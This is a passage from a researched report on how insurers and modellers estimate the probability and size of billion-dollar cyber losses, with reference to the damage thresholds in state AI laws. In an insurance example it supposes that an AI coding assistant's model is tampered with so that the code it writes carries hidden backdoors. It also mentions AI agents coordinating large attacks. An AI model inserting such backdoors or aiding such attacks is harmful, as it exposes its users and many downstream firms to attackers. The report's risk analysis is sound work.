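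The teams' estimates could also move closer together for reasons unrelated to evidence. Johansmeyer reports, from his 2024 interviews with five current and former modellers, that vendors come under pressure to respond when a client thinks a model's extreme losses are too high or too low, even if the client's view has no basis in fact. Guy Carpenter recorded one change that may partly fit this description, in which Cyence's loss estimates for small and medium-sized firms fell considerably after "research and market feedback". Clients may know things that modellers don't, so feedback isn't always a bad reason to change a model. But if every vendor adjusted its results until the same group of reinsurers was satisfied, the figures would converge on the reinsurers' opinion.

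All three vendors also build their baseline on American data and then extend it to other countries. A flaw in those data would bias all three results in the same direction, so comparing them would not reveal it.

Disagreement is more informative, since at least two of three different answers must be wrong. The range from $20.1 billion to $45.6 billion is therefore a rough minimum for the uncertainty about the 1-in-200-year loss. It isn't a confidence interval, and the true figure could lie outside it. One of Johansmeyer's interviewees, who used to work for a vendor, saw "no common ground where they are consistent" and wondered whether any part of the risk was well understood. Another modeller thought critics were unfairly blaming the models, and complained that insurers hold back claims data that would improve them.

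### Heavy tails

An estimator can also do without the vendors, fit a curve to past losses and extend it beyond the largest one. The result depends on how quickly large losses become rare. Human height has a light tail, because nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Losses from cyber disasters have a heavy tail, and the standard formula for heavy tails is the Pareto distribution:

chance that a loss exceeds x = (m ÷ x)^α, for any x above m

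Here m is the smallest loss in the data and α, the tail index, sets how fast the chance falls. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. The formula has a convenient property. Once a loss has passed $1 billion, the chance that it also passes $100 billion depends only on α:

chance of exceeding $100 billion, given that the loss exceeds $1 billion = 100^(−α)

This gives 10% if α is 0.5, 1% if α is 1 and 0.01% if α is 2.

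When α is 1 or less, the distribution has an infinite mean. If losses are divided into bands, such as $1–10 billion, $10–100 billion and $100 billion to $1 trillion, each band holds losses ten times as large as the one before. If α is 2, those losses are also a hundred times rarer, so each band adds a tenth as much to the mean as the last, and the total is finite. If α is 1, they are ten times rarer, so every band adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. If α is 0.5, they are only about three times rarer, so each band adds about three times as much as the last.

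No real loss is infinite, because the world has a finite amount to lose. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that analysts therefore cut the curve off at some maximum or make it fall faster near the end. The average then depends on where they put this limit, which nobody has observed. With α at 0.5 and m at $0.8 billion, the average loss per event is $17 billion if no loss can exceed $100 billion, $56 billion if the limit is $1 trillion, and $178 billion if it is $10 trillion.

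### An illustration with the historical losses

The 24 past events that Johansmeyer collected, each with one loss figure that he often had to pick from conflicting estimates, are enough to show how such a calculation works. The standard estimate of α is:

α = n ÷ sum of ln(loss ÷ $0.8 billion)

Here n is the number of events, ln is the natural logarithm and $0.8 billion is the minimum loss for the dataset. SoBig, at $73 billion, adds 4.51 to the sum, and Sasser, at $0.96 billion, adds 0.18. The 24 logarithms add up to 48.4, so α is 24 ÷ 48.4, or about 0.50. With that α, an event that causes at least $1 billion in losses has about a 10% chance of exceeding $100 billion.

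However, the record is very uneven over time, so an analyst could reasonably use only the seven events since 2013. Their logarithms add up to 6.76, which gives an α of 1.04 and a chance of 0.8%. The sampling error, how much α would typically vary from one set of events to another, is 0.10 for the 24 events and 0.39 for the seven. The last column of the table gives the resulting 95% interval for the chance.

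| Events used | α | Chance that a loss above $1 billion also exceeds $100 billion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.50 | 10% | 4% to 23% |
| Seven since 2013 | 1.04 | 0.8% | 0.01% to 15% |
| Same seven, with the higher estimate for CrowdStrike | 0.88 | 1.7% | 0.05% to 19% |
| Same events without NotPetya | 1.51 | 0.1% | under 0.001% to 8% |

This calculation illustrates the method and its sensitivity to the data, and is not a forecast. The recent result is especially sensitive. Replacing the $1.7 billion loss for CrowdStrike with Parametrix's $5.4 billion doubles the estimated chance, and leaving out NotPetya cuts it to about an eighth of its value. The result for all 24 events is less sensitive. It is still about 10% with the lowest published figures for the five early worms whose estimates diverge most and the highest for CrowdStrike and MOVEit.

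Each interval covers only parameter uncertainty. It assumes that the Pareto formula is right and that all the events in the calculation come from the same distribution, and both assumptions are doubtful. With α at 0.50, the formula predicts that about two of the 22 events of at least $1 billion would exceed $100 billion, but none did. If the formula were right, this would happen by chance about 9% of the time. That doesn't rule out the formula, but the probability of the very largest losses may well fall faster with size than it predicts.

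The choice of period is also a judgement. If the 17 earlier events and the seven recent ones had the same α, a difference as large as the one in the data would turn up about 7% of the time. This suggests that α changed, but the start year of 2013 was chosen after looking at the data, which makes the difference look more meaningful than it is. There is reason to expect a change, because the software and attackers of 2003 are mostly gone. Johansmeyer describes cyber catastrophes as becoming smaller but seemingly more frequent, with four events between May 2023 and July 2024.

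The choice of period affects the yearly chance even more, because the earlier years also had more events. Using all 24 events gives roughly an 8% chance each year of a loss above $100 billion, or once in 12 years. Using only the record since 2009 gives about 0.3%, or once in 300 years.

Using a single best value of α also makes the recent figure too low. The lower values that fit the seven losses raise the chance a great deal, while the higher values can reduce it only from 0.8% to nearly nothing. An estimator who starts with no strong view about α can average over all its possible values, weighting each by how well it fits the data. With S for the sum of the logarithms, the average is:

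chance = (S ÷ (S + ln 100))^n

For the seven recent events, this probability is (6.76 ÷ 11.36)⁷, or 2.6%, about three times the probability from a single value of α. For all 24 events it is 11%, almost the same as with a single value, because 24 losses give a much more precise estimate of α than seven do. Ignoring the uncertainty in α therefore makes the extreme loss look too unlikely, especially when there are few data.

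### What academic studies have found

Researchers have fitted similar curves to much larger collections of cyber losses. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* cites studies by Eling and Wirfs and by Eling and Schnell that put α between 0.6 and 0.7. In the 100-fold calculation above, that range gives a chance of 4% to 6%. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 with the Hill estimator, which applies the formula above to only the largest losses in a sample. Its estimates of α were generally below 1 across business sectors and types of incident. It warns that tails this heavy could make cyber risk uninsurable.

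*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), by contrast, fitted a heavy-tailed curve to complaints filed with France's Gendarmerie and found that the mean was finite. The people and firms who report a hack to the police probably differ from those whose losses reach a commercial database, which tends to pick up cases that made the news. Results also depend on which estimator the analyst chooses. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) treats that choice as a risk in its own right because it affects the price of insurance.

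These studies mostly measure what a cyber incident costs one organisation, whereas a damage threshold concerns the total loss across all the victims of one event. A firm can't lose much more than it is worth, but the total from a worm grows with the number of victims. Heavy tails in firms' losses make a large total more plausible, but an α of 0.65 for firms' losses does not imply the same α for the total losses from catastrophes.

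The vendors' curves have much lighter tails than either the academic estimates or the 24 events. A 1-in-200-year event is four times rarer than a 1-in-50-year event, so under the Pareto formula its loss should be 4^(1/α) times as large, which is 16 times for an α of 0.5 and four times for an α of 1. In the 2024 comparison, it was 1.8 times as large in CyberCube's model, 2.6 times in Cyence's and 3.0 times in Moody's, which corresponds to an α of about 2.3, 1.5 and 1.3.

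Part of the gap is legitimate, because policy limits cap the insured losses that the vendors report. A curve for economic losses would probably rise more steeply. Another part comes from modellers' decisions about how large losses can get. Guidewire, for example, removed the most severe events from Cyence's catalogue. This cuts off the tail of the distribution, and the average loss is very sensitive to where modellers cut it.

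### Whether scenarios and exposure data fill the gap

Modellers can reasonably object to calculations like the one with the 24 events, because a list of past losses contains only what has happened, while a model also draws on facts about what could happen, such as the technology that firms use and how well they protect it. Coalition objects to using cruder stand-ins for these facts, such as location and revenue, and says they may inflate the estimated losses.

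Scenarios can also describe events unlike any in the record. Johansmeyer cites a 2015 study for the insurance market Lloyd's of London, in which hackers black out the north-eastern United States at a cost of $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. A curve fitted to losses from email worms can't estimate the cost of a blackout. The study describes, in steps that others can check, how a loss could pass $100 billion. But a scenario like this estimates the size of a loss and not how often it would occur, and the study's highest estimate is more than four times its lowest. Johansmeyer finds it hard to give such figures much credibility, because they extrapolate so far from a thin record.

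Guy Carpenter's comparisons provide rough evidence that better data bring the models' estimates of average losses closer together, but not their estimates of extreme losses. The three models' estimates of average losses differed least for large companies, about which modellers have plenty of information, and most for tiny ones. For extreme years, the estimates differed most for large companies, because the vendors had different views of what could cause an extreme event and how far it could spread.

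*Behind the Firewall* attributes most of the remaining difference to the footprint, the number of firms an event reaches, and some to how often such events happen. Scans of firms' systems help modellers estimate the footprint, but they can't show whether a worm would reach 5,000 or 50,000 of a program's 100,000 users before someone stopped it. Modellers use expert judgement for that.

Fewer than 10% of the policyholders in the 2024 sample came with data on the technology they used, so Guy Carpenter could not fully examine the kind of information that Coalition considers essential. Richer data might still narrow the spread in extreme years, but three successive versions of the models had not narrowed it by 2024.

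Stephen Clark of Guidewire also argues in *Behind the Firewall* that modellers can learn something from each year without a major cyber event. He is right, but they can learn very little from one such year. CyberCube's model gives an insured loss of about $24 billion a 2% chance each year, and Cyence's gives it 0.5%. A year without such a loss has a probability of 98% under the first figure and 99.5% under the second, so it raises the odds in favour of Cyence's figure by about 1.5%. Starting from even odds, it would take almost 200 such years in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1. One loss of that size would multiply the odds in favour of CyberCube's figure by four. Both calculations assume that the true chance stays constant, but attackers and software will change in less than 20 years.

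## How shared technology makes losses arrive together

Much of the disagreement between the vendors' models is about how many firms one event affects. Two groups of firms with the same average loss can have very different chances of passing a billion-dollar threshold if failures are unrelated in one group but a single cause can make every firm fail in the other.

### A thousand firms with the same average loss

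Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs the firm $10 million. On average, ten firms fail each year, for an average annual loss of $100 million.

If the failures are independent, the yearly total stays fairly close to that average. The total would pass $1 billion only if more than 100 firms failed in the same year, and the chance of that is less than one in 10⁶⁰. The 1-in-200-year loss is only $190 million.

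Now suppose that half of each firm's risk comes from one provider that all 1,000 firms use. The provider fails with a probability of 0.5% a year and takes every firm down with it. The other half of the risk still comes from each firm's own separate problems. The average annual loss is:

0.5% × $10 billion + 1,000 × 0.5% × $10 million = $50 million + $50 million = $100 million

The average has not moved, but there is now a 0.5% chance each year of a $10 billion loss.

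In the other 99.5% of years, losses average only $50 million, half what the independent firms lose. An insurer judging the firms by their claims would probably conclude they were unusually safe, and it could believe this for a long time, because the provider has a 90% chance of going 20 years without a failure.

The 1-in-200-year loss doesn't help here either, because nobody can estimate a provider's reliability precisely enough. That loss is $10 billion if the provider's yearly chance of failure is 0.51%, but about $150 million if the chance is 0.49%.

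The obvious remedy is to spread the firms over several providers. The table applies if the firms are divided equally among the providers and each provider has an independent 0.5% chance of failing.

| | Average annual loss | Largest single event | Yearly chance of a single event above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | $100 million | $10 million | None |
| One shared provider | $100 million | $10 billion | 0.5% |
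| Five providers | $100 million | $2 billion | 2.5% |
| Twenty providers | $100 million | $500 million | None |

Moving from one provider to five cuts the worst event to a fifth of its size but makes a billion-dollar event five times as likely. An insurer worried about bankruptcy would welcome the change, but a developer estimating the chance of exceeding SB 53's threshold would have to report a higher probability. None of the four cases would reach OpenAI's far higher threshold.

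The five-provider row also depends on the providers failing separately. If all five run the same operating system, one flaw could stop them all at once, and the firms would be back to a $10 billion loss.

### Where the dependence comes from

Shared software is the most familiar reason that losses arrive together. The American Academy of Actuaries uses the word "monoculture" for many organisations running the same product, which lets an attacker who finds one flaw use it against all of them. Firms can also fail together without sharing any software. In Pain's classification, deceptive emails usually compromise only a few computers at any one company, but the same email can work on employees at many companies.

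Losses can also arrive together through shared cloud providers and identity providers, the services that check logins for other companies. A firm might run its systems in two clouds to keep working if one fails, but if its staff log in to both through the same identity provider, that provider is still a single point of failure. A model that records only which clouds a firm uses would not capture this dependence.

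Modellers differ on whether AI companies belong on the list. CyberCube expects that disruption at a model provider could spread across many insured firms if AI becomes part of their core operations. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports that Guy Carpenter's cyber team explored the thesis that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that matters in catastrophe models. Both views can be right, because the losses from an outage depend on what firms use AI for. A wholesaler whose staff draft emails with a chatbot loses little when the chatbot is down, but one that takes orders through an AI agent loses sales when the agent is down.

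Suppliers and customers are a third channel. Among organisations rated by Moody's, the share that suffered an incident through a third party rose from 19% in 2020 to 39% in 2025 (Hinton, 2026, *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*). Company filings provide similar but weaker evidence. The reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics compared what 91 large American companies disclosed about their risks in 2019 and 2026, and found that the average number of links between risks rose by 24% (Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*). The risks may have become more connected, or lawyers may now write longer disclosures.

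The last channel is physical infrastructure, such as electricity, cooling and buildings. On 1 March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged another in Bahrain. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that the damage caused regional outages. The effect on customers would have been much the same if hackers had caused the outages, but SB 53's cyber provision would not cover them because a missile strike is not a cyberattack. Data on how long customers took to recover would still be useful to anyone modelling a cyberattack on a cloud provider.

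### Tracing an outage through the economy

The example with 1,000 firms covers only the provider's direct customers. Those firms' customers lose money too, and economists estimate their losses with input-output models, which start from tables of how much each sector buys from every other sector.

The version that Martin Eling describes for the American Academy of Actuaries began as a tool for studying natural disasters and infrastructure failures. Its central quantity is inoperability, the share of its normal output that a sector cannot produce. In simplified form:

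sector's inoperability = direct damage + sum over suppliers of (dependence on the supplier × supplier's inoperability)

For example, in an invented economy of three sectors, an attack on telecommunications companies stops 40% of their output. Banks would lose half of their output if telecommunications stopped completely, so they lose 20%. Shops would lose 25% of their output without telecommunications and another 20% without banks, since they could not take card payments. They therefore lose 10% from the telecommunications outage (25% × 40%) and 4% from the banks' losses (20% × 20%), or 14% in all.

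Suppose that telecommunications normally earns $1 billion a day, banks $3 billion and shops $2 billion. (These figures are income after paying suppliers, because adding up sales would count the same goods each time they changed hands.) An attack on telecommunications causes daily losses of $400 million in that sector, $600 million in banks and $280 million in shops, a total of $1.28 billion. More than two thirds of the loss falls on banks and shops, which were not attacked.

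The total then depends on how quickly the economy recovers. If output returns to normal in a straight line over two weeks, the loss is half of 14 days at $1.28 billion a day, or about $9 billion. If recovery takes eight weeks, the loss is about $36 billion.

Eling and two co-authors used the full version of the model to compare six widely discussed scenarios. The table gives their estimates for the United States.

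| Scenario | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider failure | $0.54–1.26 billion |
| Attack on telecommunications | $1.5 billion |
| Attack on hospitals | $6.2–62.1 billion |
| Extortion through industrial control systems | $11.6–34.8 billion |
| Attack on city services | $23.3 billion |
| IT failure across several sectors | $24.2–47.1 billion |

The hospital estimate varies tenfold, mainly because the speed of recovery is uncertain. The cloud failure has the lowest estimated loss of the six because the team assumed that a provider could restore its service fairly quickly. In CyberCube's model, by contrast, the worst cloud losses are about as large as the worst malware losses. An estimator's answer to the billion-dollar question would therefore depend on the source, and the actuaries' own range for a cloud failure extends above and below the threshold.

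The model can overestimate or underestimate losses. It treats dependence as fixed, so the shops in the example cannot switch to cash, and it assumes that customers who could not buy a sofa on Tuesday do not come back for it the next week. Both assumptions make the estimated loss too large. The model also treats each sector as one unit, so it cannot distinguish a 40% loss of telecommunications that slows service for everyone from one that cuts off two fifths of the country, although the damage would be very different. Welburn and Strong avoided that problem by using connections between firms, but their range for NotPetya was still very wide.

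The main difficulty with using an input-output model for a legal threshold is that nearly everything it adds to the direct damage is lost output. If a court excluded lost income, it would exclude all the knock-on losses in the example and most of the direct ones. These models also don't estimate how likely the losses are.

### The largest scenarios and what they assume

In a 2015 scenario that Lloyd's produced with the University of Cambridge, hackers destabilise parts of the American grid, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC lose power. Estimates of the economic loss range from $243 billion to around $1 trillion in the worst case. Insurance Journal reported that claims could exceed $70 billion, about 7% of the worst-case loss. According to the news story *Cyber Attack on Power Grid Could Cost $1 Trillion*, the economic loss includes lost trade as ports close and disruption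 to transport and infrastructure, and the scenario also involves more deaths as health and safety systems fail.

Lloyd's and Cambridge also judged the event to be within the 1-in-200-year range that insurers should prepare for. That probability is for a kind of attack that had never happened, and 11 years without one can't confirm or refute it.

Lloyd's published a larger figure in 2023, estimating that an attack on a major financial payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Most of that is presumably lost output, since repairing a payments system would not take five years. The loss averages $700 billion a year, under 1% of world output. That makes the estimate less outlandish than it sounds, but it also means that small changes in assumptions about growth over the five years could move the total by hundreds of billions of dollars.

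GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 study by Matthew van der Merwe, works backward from a loss of $100 billion to the kind of blackout that would cause it. That blackout would leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week, which is roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

A cyberattack in Ukraine in December 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 people for up to six hours, or at most 1.4 million person-hours. An outage affecting 100 million people for a week would total 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as many.

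The same figures can be used to estimate smaller thresholds roughly. A loss of $100 billion over 700 million person-days is about $143 per person per day. At that rate, a $1 billion blackout would need seven million person-days, such as a million people without power for a week. That is about 120 times the disruption in Ukraine, compared with 12,000 times for a $100 billion loss. The real multiple is probably higher, because a blackout costs less per hour at the start than on the fifth day, when generators have run out of fuel and food has spoiled.

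GovAI's loss estimate is less than half of Lloyd's lower estimate and a tenth of its upper one, for a blackout affecting about the same number of people. The gap may come partly from how long each outage lasts and partly from how far each team traced the losses through the economy.

GovAI examined two ways to cause the $100 billion blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical grid equipment, or they could set off a cascading failure and keep the grid from recovering. In both cases, the limit is attackers' capacity to organise many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, rather than a single technical obstacle that an AI model might remove.

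This limit may not hold. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that skilled labour has been the main constraint on the number of attacks and that frontier AI is removing it. A large team of AI agents might supply the coordination that criminals lack. GovAI's partial answer is that a system able to do this for unskilled attackers would probably pose more serious risks in other areas, so developers should already have had reason to act. States may be able to do this without AI, but the prospect of retaliation deters them outside a war. These are good reasons not to build costly safeguards around the $100 billion blackout alone, but they do not make the blackout itself less likely.

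GovAI considers attacks that cause $10 billion of damage qualitatively easier, and suggests that they may be a more useful basis for developers' capability thresholds. As of March 2026, the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. That month, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) quoted a senior energy official who said that the growing grid was giving adversaries more to attack.

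### Whether cyber damage has a ceiling

Johansmeyer, who compiled the dataset of past cyber disasters, thinks scenarios like these are unrealistic. His main reason is that people can undo the effects of a cyberattack much faster than they can rebuild after a storm (Johansmeyer 2024, *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*).

Johansmeyer compares the Ukrainian blackout with Hurricane Ida, which left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week in 2021. That was at least 130 times the person-hours lost in Ukraine. Crews had to replace more than 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers on site. After most cyberattacks, the equipment is intact and technicians can restore it from a copy of the software. He concludes that the speed of recovery "appears to have created an upper limit" on the economic effect of cyberattacks.

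He also compares reach with cost. WannaCry infected computers in about 150 countries and cost around $4 billion, while Hurricane Ian mostly affected Florida and the Carolinas and cost around $100 billion. Lloyd's figure of $3.5 trillion would be more than ten times the cost of all 21 cyber disasters he had recorded by 2024, and over 80% of the cost of natural disasters between 1998 and 2021.

The argument fits the input-output example, in which the loss is the daily damage multiplied by the time to recover. Cyberattacks can cause very large daily damage because software is not confined by national borders, but recovery has usually been quick. The argument also explains better than luck does why so many widespread attacks have cost so little. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) adds that a large-scale attack on a grid would be extremely difficult to carry out.

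Recovery is quick only if the means of recovery survive, and attackers know this. Hinton (2026), in *An Intruder Spent At Least Nine Days Inside Backup Servers*, describes a break-in during October 2026 in which the intruder targeted a victim's backup servers. An analyst at the security firm Huntress told Hinton that ransomware gangs do this because it "removes the victim's recovery option". Malware that destroys data is also becoming more common. Pain reports that more new varieties appeared in 2022 than in the previous ten years combined. One of Maersk's offices happened to be offline during NotPetya, and a firm without that luck could take much longer to recover.

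Ukraine had power back within six hours, but its grid had not fully recovered. According to the law firm Hunton's summary of an investigation by the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, operators restored power by switching to manual control and remained constrained for a substantial period afterwards. A second attack in the following weeks might have been harder to reverse.

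Other attacks caused disruption that lasted for days or longer. Ransomware led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency in 2022. *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an August 2026 opinion article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, refers to Iranian hackers who shut down a British power plant for several days, although the plant was minor and the damage small. The 2014 attack on a German steel mill left its owner with physical damage to repair.

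Even when an attack destroys no equipment, theft can't be reversed, because a company can restore its files but can't take back what criminals copied. Repair also takes skilled people, who are in short supply when thousands of firms need them in the same week. Johansmeyer's evidence comes from events small enough for the available specialists to handle. Federal help may not fill the gap, since CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* judged that the government's coordination in smaller attacks already needed improvement.

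So cyber damage probably has no fixed ceiling but tends strongly to cost less than its reach suggests. The strength of this tendency depends on preparation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one expert compared AI-enabled attacks to earthquakes in places that have learned to rebuild, and called the attacks "likely recoverable if we prepare".

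Reversibility is a good reason to lower the estimated probability of a $100 billion loss, but a much weaker reason to lower that of a $1 billion loss. NotPetya and WannaCry each caused more than $1 billion in losses, even though most of their victims were soon working again. Quick recovery limits the loss per victim, but an attack with enough victims can still cause $1 billion in losses within a few days.

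### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, two flaws in the programming language PHP gave modellers something close to a test. PHP runs about 70% of websites, and the flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers noticed several PHP bugs in 2024, but the maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team called Calif used AI to help work out how to exploit them.

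The exposure went well beyond websites, as CyberCube found PHP inside more than 600 other technologies. Many customers can't repair those products themselves or don't know that they contain PHP (Howard, 2026, *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers*; Hinton). In theory, PHP was like the shared provider in the example above, but with far more than 1,000 firms exposed.

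The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months giving fixes to the largest hosting companies before it published them on 21 October. *NSA warns of critical website flaw* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Wikipedia and several European government websites went offline as a precaution. Amazon saw attempts to use the flaws four days before the fixes came out, and there were soon millions of them.

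Yet Whittaker, who had expected a wave of mass hacking, found by 30 October that none had come. Insurers had not received large numbers of claims on cyber policies by 4 November either.

A modeller asked in September to estimate the cost of such a flaw would have followed the steps of a catastrophe model. The numbers below are invented, and the loss per affected firm is $50,000, the same as for the small firms in the accounting-program worm.

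| Step | Firms remaining | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All firms that run the software | 1,000,000 | $50 billion |
| Half have not yet installed the fix | 500,000 | $25 billion |
| The attack works on one in ten of their versions | 50,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Attackers do harm at one in ten before the firm reacts | 5,000 | $250 million |

The first row is 200 times the last. Changing either one-in-ten figure to one in two would raise the final loss from $250 million to $1.25 billion, which is over the legal threshold. The modeller would have known the first row fairly well from scans but would have had to guess the other three.

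A forecast of patching based on past data would probably have been too pessimistic for the big hosting companies. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) reports that in 2025 firms took a median of 43 days to finish patching a flaw, and fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the American government's list of those known to be in use by attackers. In this case, a few hosting companies could protect a huge number of customers before most attackers had heard of the problem. In July 2026, the website software WordPress similarly forced an update onto affected sites, as Coalition's *WP2Shell Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* describes. When many customers depend on one company, a single flaw can reach all of them, but the company can also repair it for all of them. A model that leaves out these shared repairs will overstate the loss.

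The same data would have been too optimistic for everyone else, because only about a third of the PHP installations that scanners could identify ran versions that the fixes covered. The owners of the rest could not fix the problem by installing a patch.

Variety among those old installations may have protected them. Coalition's chief underwriting officer, Tiago Henriques, told clients that PHP runs in so many versions and configurations that an attack built for one usually fails on another. A modeller who treated the "70% of websites" as identical would have missed this. The protection may not last. The security training company OffSec pointed to researchers who had used AI to do in a week what once took a top team months.

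Several firms did publish forecasts, but only after the fixes were out. CyberCube expected the risk to shrink as firms installed the fixes, rather than cause a single catastrophe. Moody's expected losses to reach different victims at different times, and the rating agency AM Best warned that attackers might wait before acting. AM Best also called the flaws the kind of systemic risk that had "long worried cyber insurers" (Jones, 2026, *Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell*). CyberCube (2026) had made a similar forecast in May about flaws in the Linux operating system, expecting a steady rise in successful attacks rather than one large event.

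The quiet weeks after 21 October fit these forecasts, but they would also fit a forecast that little would happen. Coalition argues that claims always trail break-ins by weeks, because an intruder may wait before stealing data or demanding a ransom. Coalition sells security services as well as insurance, so it has some interest in keeping clients alert, but the delay is real. The problem also continued. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported that the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, including one left over from an incomplete October repair. In early December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether October had been an emergency or an overreaction.

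If the losses come slowly, the state AI laws will be hard to apply to them. Many unrelated gangs could use the same two flaws over the next year and together cause more than $1 billion of damage, without any one gang's attacks reaching the threshold for a single incident.

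## What insurers do when they cannot estimate a probability

Insurers have to sell cyber policies before anyone can estimate how often a shared flaw will cause a billion-dollar loss. They protect themselves from the largest events mainly through contract terms that limit what they pay, regardless of how likely those events are.

### A cap that needs no probability

In August 2026 the reinsurer Gen Re worked through an invented example. An insurer has sold 10,000 cyber policies to medium-sized companies. Each policy has a limit of $2 million, and premiums average $15,000 a year, or $150 million in total. About 2% of the clients suffer an ordinary incident each year, at an average cost of $250,000. The insurer therefore expects 200 claims a year costing $50 million, and can set a price from its own records.

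Now suppose that 4,000 of the clients use the same AI coding assistant, and someone tampers with the underlying model so that the code it writes contains a hidden way in for attackers. No insurer has ever paid claims for such an event, so this is uncertainty in Knight's sense. The insurer can still calculate the most it would have to pay:

4,000 policies × $2 million = $8 billion

That is 53 years of premiums. The insurer's remedy is a sub-limit, a lower limit that applies to one kind of loss. If it pays each client at most $100,000 for losses that arrive through a shared software supplier, the total becomes:

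4,000 policies × $100,000 = $400 million

The result is the same whether the event happens once in ten years or once in ten thousand, because the calculation uses only the number of policies and the limit on each. But the insurer must know which clients use which supplier. If it has overlooked a supplier that all 10,000 clients share, the most it could pay for one event is $1 billion.

Insurers also need a rule for deciding when the lower limit applies. The industry's model wording defines a widespread event by a count, such as one cause affecting five or more outside computer systems, and each insurer can change the number. A single limit then applies to all of a client's losses from that event, however many separate incidents the client suffers.

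Reinsurers cap their payments too. Insurers pass on about half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, according to the Geneva Association (2026). Under the most common arrangement, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of both premiums and claims, but many contracts cap its payments at around 300% of the premiums it received. If the insurer in the example passes on half of its business, its reinsurer receives $75 million and pays at most $225 million. With the sub-limit, claims from the tampered model and a normal year total $450 million, so the reinsurer's half equals its $225 million cap. Without the sub-limit, claims would reach $8.05 billion and the insurer would owe $7.825 billion after reinsurance, which it could not pay.

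Pressure on these limits may grow. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* suggests that some companies may need cover twice as large as today's average. In Gen Re's example, doubling every policy limit would raise the insurer's exposure to $16 billion without the sub-limit, but exposure would stay at $400 million with it.

### Exclusions and catastrophe bonds

An exclusion removes a type of loss from the policy. The insurance market Lloyd's of London requires its standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks, in addition to any exclusion for war. Such clauses are hard to apply because someone has to establish who carried out the attack. The White House took about eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya. Courts also have not settled what counts as cyber war for insurance purposes, according to FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026),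 a comment sent to the US Treasury by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

National governments are among the few attackers that might be able to black out a large part of a power grid. Insurers' figures that exclude attacks by governments can therefore omit some of the largest losses a damage threshold is meant to cover. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the US federal government, but not attacks by foreign governments.

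Insurers can also pass extreme losses to investors through catastrophe bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) explains these bonds and proposes them for AI developers. A separate company sells the bond and holds the investors' money in safe assets. The insurer or developer pays the investors yearly. If a defined catastrophe occurs, some or all of the money goes towards the losses, and the investors cannot lose more than they put in.

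The yearly payment is several times the expected loss, to reward investors for the uncertainty:

yearly payment = expected loss + expected loss × risk multiple

Past bonds had multiples of roughly 2 to 5. For AI catastrophes, Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a yearly payment of 10% to 14% of the money invested. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most half of SB 53's threshold. The 2% is their own estimate, so the proposal still needs a probability to set the price, but not the maximum payment.

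### How insurers treat AI losses now

Two RAND researchers, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, spent much of 2026 reading the policy wordings that American insurers file with state regulators. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, reports that they sorted insurers into three groups. Some exclude AI losses, such as Berkley, which filed an exclusion so broad that it extends to a company's public statements about AI. Others explicitly cover certain losses, as Munich Re does when an AI model performs badly or invents facts. Most insurers neither exclude AI losses nor explicitly cover them.

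RAND inferred the size of this silent group by elimination. A silent insurer's client may be covered, but nobody will know until there is a claim and perhaps a lawsuit. Most of NotPetya's insured losses came from policies that neither explicitly covered nor excluded cyberattacks.

State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. But insurers don't have to use these exclusions. In the trade article *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI*, sources said they rarely see American insurers use them, partly because insurers competing for clients do not want to offer less.

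CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum) divides AI losses into six families, such as bad decisions by AI agents, attacks that use AI, and failures of a shared model. It sets these against 11 types of insurance policy in a grid and leaves all 66 squares blank for each insurer to mark as covered, excluded or unclear. Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, considers the blank grid the most useful page because the answers depend on each insurer's policy wording.

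Laux and colleagues expect cyber and crime policies generally to keep covering losses when criminals use AI to hack faster or run more convincing scams. A worm written with an AI model's help would lead to ordinary cyber claims, subject to the usual limits on widespread events.

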